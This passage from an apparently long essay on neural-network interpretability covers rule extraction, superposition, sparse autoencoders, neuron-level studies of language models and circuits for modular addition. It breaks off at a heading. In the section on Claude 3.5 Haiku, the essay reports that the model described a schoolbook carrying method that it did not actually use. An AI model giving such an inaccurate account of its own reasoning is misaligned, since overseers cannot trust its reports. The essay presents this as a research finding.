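| At least 2 of 3 inputs are on | 3 | 1 rule |
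| Exactly 2 of 6 | 15 | 1 rule: at least 2 and not at least 3 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 1 rule |
| An odd number of 20 | 524,288 | 10 rules: at least 1 and not 2, at least 3 and not 4, and so on |

Whether a network's rules are too many to use therefore depends on the language they are written in. If the language also includes the phrase "an odd number of", the last row can be shortened to a single rule. If it includes "if this weighted sum exceeds this threshold", every on-or-off unit can be written as a one-line rule, but those rules merely copy out the network. The compactness claim is therefore definite only when its defender specifies the language. M-of-N rules seem a fair choice because people use them, for instance when a psychiatric diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms.

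### From weights to M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked out a method for finding such rules. They built a network from a set of approximately correct rules, trained it on examples, and then extracted the improved rules. The extraction has six steps:

1. Sort the weights coming into each unit into groups of similar size.
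2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove the groups that make no difference to whether the unit comes on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write one rule for each unit, stating which weighted sum must exceed the threshold.
6. Replace the weighted sum with simple counts where possible.

In one of their examples, a unit has seven incoming weights, which form a group of four at 1.1 and a group of three at 6.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the small weights can never affect whether the unit activates, so step 3 removes them. This leaves the rule "2 of these 3" for the inputs with large weights.

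The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. Hidden unit 8 in the logic network, for example, has activations of 0.03 for "or" and 0.11 for "if … then". The method would treat both as off and lose the distinction between them. It also assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged, which lets the researchers reuse the names from the original rules. A network trained from random weights has no original rules to take names from.

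Towell and Shavlik applied it to two problems in molecular biology: recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA at which a cell starts to read a gene, and finding splice junctions, the points at which a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. The biologists' original rules for promoters recognised none of the 53 real ones, because they required every listed nucleotide (a "letter" of DNA) to be in place. The extracted rules accepted partial matches. One required two out of three particular nucleotides and none of three unwanted ones. Nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections, though Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky". An earlier kind of method, limited to plain rules, produced 322 rules.

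On the training examples, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. Much of the overall agreement may therefore have arisen because the rules and the network were both usually right about DNA. On new splice junctions, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network. Towell and Shavlik attributed this to extraction having removed small weights that fitted chance patterns in the training examples.

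That is good for a biologist but a problem for anyone who wants to know what the network had learned, since the small weights were part of what it had learned. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* separates these two aims. If the rules are going to replace the network, their accuracy is what matters, but if they are supposed to explain it, they should also reproduce its mistakes.

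Later work suggests that the method does not carry over easily to larger networks. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for M-of-N rules one layer at a time. It often found no rules for the internal layers that were both short and accurate, although very short rules described some final layers almost perfectly.

### TREPAN

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN, a program that uses a network only as a source of answers, without examining its weights. From those answers it builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. Starting from a single node, it repeatedly expands the node where doing so could most increase the tree's fidelity to the network. It scores each node by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which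 the tree and the network disagree. A node that 10% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a node that 40% reach, with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.

TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose the question at each node. If too few training examples reach the node, it generates more by drawing each feature at random, consistent with the earlier answers, and runs them through the network. It finds the best single question and then tries to extend it into an M-of-N question. A branch ends when the network gives the same answer for nearly all its cases, and Craven and Shavlik limited every tree to 15 questions.

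They tested the trees on new examples from four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures. Each problem has two possible answers, so when the tree and the network disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. For heart disease, they disagree on 5.9% of cases, and the network's accuracy is 2.7 percentage points higher. The tree is therefore right and the network wrong on (5.9 − 2.7)/2 = 1.6% of cases. The network is wrong on 15.5% of cases in total, so the tree repeats about 90% of its mistakes.

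| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree | Network's errors repeated by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 58% |
| Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 83% |

For heart disease and Congress, about a dozen questions in ordinary terms capture most of what is peculiar to each network, including where it goes wrong. This is good evidence against the compactness claim for those two networks, but it doesn't refute the exactness claim, because even the best tree differs from its network on one case in 24.

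TREPAN's trees also don't show how a network reaches its answers. They describe the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different answers. The two exclusive-or networks described earlier have the same boundary, so TREPAN could not distinguish them, although one detects "both" and the other "neither". Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, make the same criticism of popular recent tools for explaining single decisions, which measure how the output responds to the input but leave out the mechanism in between.

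### Finite automata

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their hidden activations back in with the next symbol. The natural rules for such a network form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states whose next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. For example, an automaton that rejects every string with three 0s in a row needs four states: one for when the last symbol wasn't a 0, one for after a single 0, one for after two 0s in a row, and one for rejected strings. With two possible symbols, that makes eight rules of the form "in this state, on this symbol, go to that state".

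Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata by dividing the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, so two units with q = 3 give nine boxes. Their program starts in the box that contains the network's initial activations, tries a 0 and a 1 separately from that point, and notes which boxes the network enters. Every new box becomes a state, and the program repeats this from each new state until it finds no new boxes. In their two-unit example, it reached six of the nine. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave alike.

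For their main test, Omlin and Giles randomly generated a ten-state automaton and trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings that it had classified. The networks misclassified 0.84% of all strings of up to 15 symbols, while the best extracted automata misclassified 0.01%. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the error rates were 4.59% and 0.02%. Omlin and Giles did not report fidelity, but these figures limit how high it could have been. Because the automata were almost always right, they must have disagreed with their networks nearly every time the networks were wrong. On the long strings, they therefore disagreed at least 4.57% of the time on average.

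They attributed the networks' errors to internal states that become less stable as a string gets longer. If so, the automaton describes what a network would do if its states stayed put. This is the relation that Smolensky expected between hard rules and the soft processing beneath them. The evidence is better than his circuit model provided, because training produced the states and no designer wired them in. (Extraction has improved since. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful automata for every language in a standard set of small test languages.)

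### The wheel and the observer

One network can yield several automata. Omlin and Giles extracted different automata from the same network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They chose the smallest, which usually came closest to the true grammar.

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that such automata can be illusions. Two states of a machine are the same only if they lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow, and nothing guarantees this for two points in the same box. He ran a small recurrent network from 1,000 starting points, all within 0.01 of a centre. The outputs began to differ at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the whole region the network could reach. Smaller boxes would only delay this. An extracted machine's next state would seem random, although the network is deterministic.

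Kolen's other example was a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right, and writes down "l" or "r". This gives a run of r's followed by an almost equally long run of l's. Describing such sequences for wheels of every speed requires a grammar that can match two counts, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the grammar has to match three counts, which requires a still more powerful kind of grammar. The wheel is the same in both cases, so Kolen attributed the difference to the "researcher's bias".

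The argument is a serious objection to extracting an automaton from a network and calling it the network's knowledge. It doesn't make all such descriptions arbitrary, though, because Kolen's definition of a state supplies a test. Researchers can start the network from two points in the same box, give it the same continuations from each, and check whether the outputs ever differ. His chaotic network fails this test quickly. A network with well-separated clusters may pass it for any string that people care about, and then it hardly matters that the researchers chose the boxes. Kolen did not object to engineers who want only the automaton and discard the network.

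### Hard to find, hard to check

Rule extraction also has mathematical limits. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) showed that finding the shortest set of plain rules for a trained network is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network, and few computer scientists expect anyone to find one. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether given rules hold for a network, whether they contradict each other, and whether they cover every input. Most versions of these questions are also intractable in the worst case. A single exception refutes a rule, and a network with a few hundred inputs has too many possible cases to check one by one.

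Both results concern the worst case, and extracting rules from the networks that people train may be much easier. Neither result shows that short rules don't exist. Golea's result also does little to show that networks are unusual, because extracting rules directly from data is often NP-hard too. The results do support the weaker wording of Smolensky's claim, which concerns only tractable descriptions.

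### Is a working network a theory?

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network that behaves like a person may help someone develop a theory of what the person does, but is not itself such a theory or a simulation of one. If nobody can say in detail how the network works, psychologists have replaced one thing they do not understand with another. This is a problem for the strong form of the thesis, because the less a network's knowledge can be restated, the less the network explains.

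Mark Seidenberg, who had built a well-known network model of reading with McClelland, answered in 1993 with a distinction borrowed from Chomsky, as Goldsmith (1998) recounts. Descriptive theories summarise the regularities in a body of data, while explanatory theories derive those regularities from more general principles. A list of extracted rules would be a descriptive theory. An explanatory theory would rest on principles about units, learning and experience, which one could state without listing what any particular network knows.

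This answer is reasonable if the principles actually explain the behavior, but that can be hard to tell. The past-tense network's childlike errors, for example, may have come from its training schedule rather than from how networks learn.

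## Do single units in modern networks stand for concepts?

Researchers now call the search for readable structure inside networks mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes Hinton's family-tree network and the automata of Omlin and Giles in the field's history. But a modern language model has hundreds of thousands of hidden units, far more than the six Hinton had to label.

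Under Smolensky's hypothesis 8b, concepts are patterns over many units. Each unit takes part in many patterns and stands for something finer-grained than an ordinary concept. Until recently, most of the field would have agreed. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) tells philosophers that a single neuron in a language model very rarely has a straightforward meaning. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this view was mistaken.

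### Neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, then an MLP block, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each token separately. A language model's neurons are the hidden units of its MLP blocks. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. In many current models the activation can be positive or negative, and these two signs are the neuron's poles. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds the opposite of its output vector.

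A concept could be a pattern over neurons or a pattern over the numbers in the stream, and the difference matters for 8b. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which can favor using single neurons for single purposes during training. No such function acts separately on each number in the stream, so it would be surprising if each number meant something by itself.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite Smolensky for the point that concepts need not line up with neurons, but they think the field gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's outputs instead of the activations inside it. Arora and colleagues tested both on beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They ranked the units by estimated influence on this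 choice and set all but the top ones to their average values. Using the activations inside the block reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about a hundred. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

Two hundred units are a small part of the model, but still a lot for something as simple as whether a subject is plural. The result suggests that neurons are more useful than people had thought, and it fits the claim that concepts are patterns.

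### Two features in one number

The case against interpreting neurons one at a time began with image models. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping patterns for them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks that did this when the features were rare enough.

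*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle with two features and a single number. In a simplified version, each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores h, the first minus the second. Later units can treat a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only if both features are on, because h is then 0. If each feature is independently on for 1% of inputs, the network misses the first feature in 1% of the cases where it is on. If each is on for half of all inputs, the network misses the first feature in half of those cases. Rare features can therefore share units with few errors.

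The method depends on the nonlinear step that separates positive from negative. Without it, a readout that just multiplies h by a constant and adds another leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, however rare the features are. The interference is the same kind as in the memory for the smells of a rose and a steak, where overlapping patterns added unwanted amounts to the right answer.

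Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a network represents two features across two neurons, one feature with the pattern (0.7, 0.7) and the other with (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron responds to both features, but the patterns don't interfere, and there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Hypothesis 8b would be true of this network, so the hypothesis doesn't depend on superposition. Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

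### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping patterns, someone who wants to read them has to find the patterns first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first through a much larger hidden layer, most of which has to stay off. It approximates a list of activations x as

> x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. For any one input, nearly all the f's are 0. Researchers then look at the inputs that make each f nonzero and try to name what those inputs have in common.

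In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the AI company Anthropic applied this method to a small language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. When a rater scored how interpretable the neurons themselves were, on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output described the model as the bridge.

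The network represented the Golden Gate Bridge, an ordinary concept, as a pattern, much as described in 8b. The 2023 result is better evidence for 8b, though, because it concerned neurons. The later features were patterns over the residual stream, where almost any feature would be spread out.

An autoencoder also may not find the network's own features. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the real activations at one layer with the autoencoder's copy usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Shi and colleagues reported that autoencoders whose patterns had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a feature unless changing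 the feature also changes what the model does, as it did for the bridge. Even then, a description in nameable features left out a good deal of what the network computed. This is roughly what Smolensky meant by an imprecise description, although better autoencoders might leave out less.

More basically, a direction may not have a single meaning. If it did, adding more of it should strengthen the same effect, and adding two directions should combine their effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Smolensky's hypothesis 8c led him to expect such problems in nonlinear networks. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so the experiments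 show that such directions exist but not how often the model itself uses them.

### Cammarata changes sides

Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition, withdrew much of it in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its standard examples. One was a circuit in the same image model, in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal over a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata had thought this stored the car signal so that later neurons could recover it. But no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for this kind of storage.

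The image model with the cat-and-car neuron had many such neurons, and almost none in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that lack of room was not the cause.

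Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative would count as two successes. The figure also depends on how one counts weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and somebody must decide whether that is still one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

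Whether a neuron stands for a single concept depends largely on when several responses count as one job. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new responses during training that build on its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the trained neuron would find that it responds both to "iy" and to a phrase without that sequence, and might reasonably call it polysemantic. The neuron's history shows that the mixture isn't arbitrary, but the two responses still don't form a single ordinary concept.

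### How many neurons does one word need?

Cammarata's colleagues followed in November with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has its neurons divided into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. The researchers kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

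They also traced what made each neuron fire and what its output then affected. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare role related to tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. This model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

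The 73% is more informative than the 95%. Almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate Colorado passages from random ones, but predicting a neuron's activation token by token requires knowing what the neuron does. Even so, the descriptions worked best when the neuron fired strongly, and more than a quarter of the repairable damage was left unrepaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

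The choice of texts matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked how well the descriptions would work on gibberish, on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The question is fair because a neuron that does one thing in ordinary text could do another in text that nobody tested.

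On November 28 came a study of 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. All four families of dense models, which have no experts, showed the same two trends:

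| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also corrected Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons that its method keeps. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-on expert untouched. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share to about 18%, though 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this applies to the model that Goodfire tested.

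These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for one token and still have a clear label for each. But the study undermines the hope that labels make the model easy to understand, because someone reading one label per second would need more than three days without a break to get through the neurons behind a single predicted token. That supports the compactness claim, at least for descriptions that list neurons one by one. Shorter descriptions may exist for particular tasks, as the 200 neurons for verbs suggest.

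### "John" the Ripper and John the Evangelist

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of John the Evangelist, to whom tradition attributes the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, though it seems to have two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs alone. An automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention John.

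Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated one in another, for example by changing sign. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a reader doesn't need to work out its meaning again for each layer.

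Their results on facts are closer to what the connectionists of the 1980s expected. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so no single neuron held the fact. But the neurons involved generally stood for things related to it. The 1986 chapters that described memories as overlapping sets of weights gave little reason to expect this. Ramsey and colleagues inferred from the overlap that it makes no sense to ask which stored information produced an answer. If the neurons involved stand for identifiable things, the question makes more sense than they thought, though the answer will usually be a long list.

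Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, explain how one MLP block can hold so many facts. They calculate the block's weights directly from a list of facts, without training, by treating the block as an associative memory like the one for the rose and the steak. Storing F facts takes a number of weights roughly proportional to F × log F. No method could do much better, because the logarithm counts the yes-or-no choices needed to pick out one answer, which is about 20 for a million possible answers. Other researchers had measured about the same rate in trained language models. The construction proves that shared weights can store facts this efficiently and still work inside a transformer, but a trained model might reach the same efficiency differently.

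A companion study gives indirect evidence that single neurons do not hold all that a model represents about a topic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers can combine many activations, which would help if the relevant information is spread across neurons, but they also learn from the examples, so this isn't a clean test. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

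Both camps may be right about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so compression is needed far more in the stream. Linsefors also argues that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. If this is right, the results from autoencoders trained on the stream do not conflict with the neuron studies.

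### Does a label make a neuron conceptual?

A neuron with a short label may still be subconceptual in Smolensky's sense. His own subconceptual features had short descriptions, such as "brown liquid touching porcelain" and "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which is clear enough to a phonetician. He placed them below the conceptual level because people do not consciously use them when they think about coffee or form the past tense. Whether a neuron is conceptual therefore depends on whether its label names something a person would use in thinking about the task.

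Of the neurons in the dispute, those for Colorado and the Titanic pass this test. The one that makes "John" more likely does not obviously pass, since someone asked who wrote the fourth Gospel would not use an idea that covers both the apostle and a piece of software. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" fails. Cammarata's 90% refers to neurons with one job, and neither side has counted how many of those jobs are ordinary concepts.

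A unit that represents only one thing can also take part in many patterns. In Hinton's family-tree network, one unit encoded only a person's generation, but it was part of the pattern for every person. The "John" neuron similarly contributes to facts about unrelated people and things. Both are consistent with 8b. A neuron reserved for one whole concept would count against 8b's claim that each unit takes part in many patterns. The Colorado neuron comes close, with tornadoes as a rare exception.

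Such neurons pose a problem for Smolensky's reasoning as well as his conclusion. He had argued that units with word-sized meanings could not perform tasks such as answering questions, but models that answer questions very well contain many units of this kind. These models also contain many other kinds of units, so a model made only of units with word-sized meanings might still fail as he predicted.

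The claim that concepts are patterns over many units has held up much better. It fits the findings that verb agreement involves 200 neurons and that some facts survive changes to a few neurons. The claim may hold even more strongly in larger networks. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. In the larger network, "car" is therefore a family of overlapping patterns, rather like coffee in Smolensky's example, except that each member may itself be a concept with an ordinary name.

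Hypothesis 8b is therefore too strong as a claim about every unit, though it is probably right about how these networks represent most concepts. The extent of the overstatement depends on the mix of things the labels name. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90% figure. To be relevant to Smolensky's claim, the study would have to record what kind of thing each label names, as well as how many labels a neuron needs.

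## Can the computations of modern networks be written down as rules?

Even reliable labels for every neuron would not show how the neurons work together. Smolensky's hypothesis 8c is about these interactions, and holds that the laws by which one pattern affects another are generally tractable only in terms of units and weights. Since 2022, researchers have written out such laws for a few circuits, some in tiny networks trained for one task and some in commercial language models.

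### Addition on a circle

The clearest success came in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained only to add numbers modulo 113. Counting modulo 113 starts again from 0 after 112, so 70 + 60 is 130 − 113, or 17.

The trained network places every number on five circles. Each circle has 113 evenly spaced positions and its own frequency k, which is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The number a sits k × a positions round, ignoring full turns. On the first circle, 70 sits at position 76, because 14 × 70 = 980, which is eight full turns and 76 positions more. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and its attention and MLP blocks combine these as in two identities from school trigonometry:

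> cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
> sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the last step, the network compares the resulting position with the position of every possible answer. The cosine of the angle between two positions is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise. For each answer, the network adds up the cosines from the five circles, and it outputs the answer with the highest total.

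| Frequency | Position of 70 | Position of 60 | Position of the sum | Cosine for 17 | Cosine for 18 | Cosine for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 76 | 49 | 12 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 77 | 66 | 30 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 45 | 87 | 19 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 2 | 34 | 36 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 24 | 69 | 93 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | | | | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

One circle would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. On the first circle, 25 is only one position away from 17 and would score 0.998. If all five circles count equally, no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

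Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that the last layer uses, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the network did worse than random guessing.

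The compactness claim is false of this network. It has about 226,000 weights, and a table of its answers would have 12,769 lines, but its method can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. The description is also very accurate, since the waves account for 95% of the variation in the scores that the network gives to possible answers. The loss fell when the researchers used only the waves, so the remaining 5% does slight harm if anything.

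This finding bears less clearly on the exactness claim, because the network's steps are described in terms of cosines, while a person adding 70 and 60 thinks of digits and perhaps a carried one. The rule "Add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is over 112" describes the network's answers in ordinary terms but not its steps. Smolensky's 2012 essay had allowed for this combination. He had less reason to expect that the process would also have a short description, in terms that are neither everyday concepts nor a list of weights.

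### The same network before it had a rule

For about the first 1,400 passes through its training data, the network memorised the 3,800 or so sums it was given. The circuit for the waves then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, with no visible improvement on new sums. The network suddenly began to get new sums right only after that, as the memorised answers faded from the weights. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

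Weight decay, a part of the training method that steadily shrinks all the weights, apparently drove the change. Solving the task with waves uses smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay pushes the networks towards waves. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched.

This matters for the compactness claim because the architecture and the data stayed the same throughout training. Early on, the network got the sums it had seen right and most others wrong, so one could hardly describe its behaviour without listing the sums it got right. Later, a few lines were enough to describe it. Whether a network's knowledge has a short description therefore depends on what training has favoured, and can't be inferred just from the fact that the knowledge is stored in weights.

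Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to use a different and less readable algorithm, because earlier analyses found that they used every frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed this finding to how the analyses described the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers only requires adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same result, because 2 × 6 = 12 = 7 + 5. When the researchers described each number by its exponent, the network's representations again consisted of a few waves. As with rules that count conditions in early networks, the length of the description depended on the terms used.

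A short description of one network may be wrong about another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changes in training settings produce different circuits for the same sums, and that networks without attention used every available frequency while transformers used only a few. Sawant and Krejčí write that if similar networks did not tend to develop similar circuits, the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, since each model could have its own procedure for everything. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the variants share an algorithm at a more abstract level. If so, the general law exists, but it describes any particular network less fully than the waves do.

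### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A network that only adds is easier to describe with rules than one that does many things. In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that had learned arithmetic along with many other skills. The researchers used a method they call circuit tracing. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from features that are mostly inactive, and then traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

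*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model it studied adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 makes roughly 92. The other works only on the last digits, like an entry in a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to get 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92.

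Neither path carries a one. The rough estimate determines the tens digit instead, provided it is close enough. If it came out at 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The model had presumably learned to give such explanations from texts in which people give them, and had learned to add separately, so the rule a network states is evidently a poor guide to the rule it follows. This separation resembles Smolensky's two processors, except that here the explicit rule played no part in the calculation.

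This description challenges hypothesis 8c more than the one with the waves does. "Ends in 6" and "about 92" are ordinary concepts, and people use estimates and last digits to check sums. The description also covers the model's steps as well as its answers.

It is much less complete, however. The researchers reported that tracing gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to the companion paper on the method, a model with the substitute in place of its MLP blocks predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. For a single prompt, they could correct the output by adding the missing amounts back in as errors, but this leaves part of the computation unexplained. Bushnaq had warned of this in 2024, noting that studying circuits requires replacing the activations at several layers at once, which may add to the loss of performance.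 The method also takes attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

Other studies of arithmetic have described fairly similar models differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and make answers that fit the pattern more likely. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix, and argued that they add by rotation, much as the small network does. These accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to part of a circle can look as if it is applying a heuristic. But each account probably leaves something out, since both describe the same process well in different terms.

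### Rules for attention

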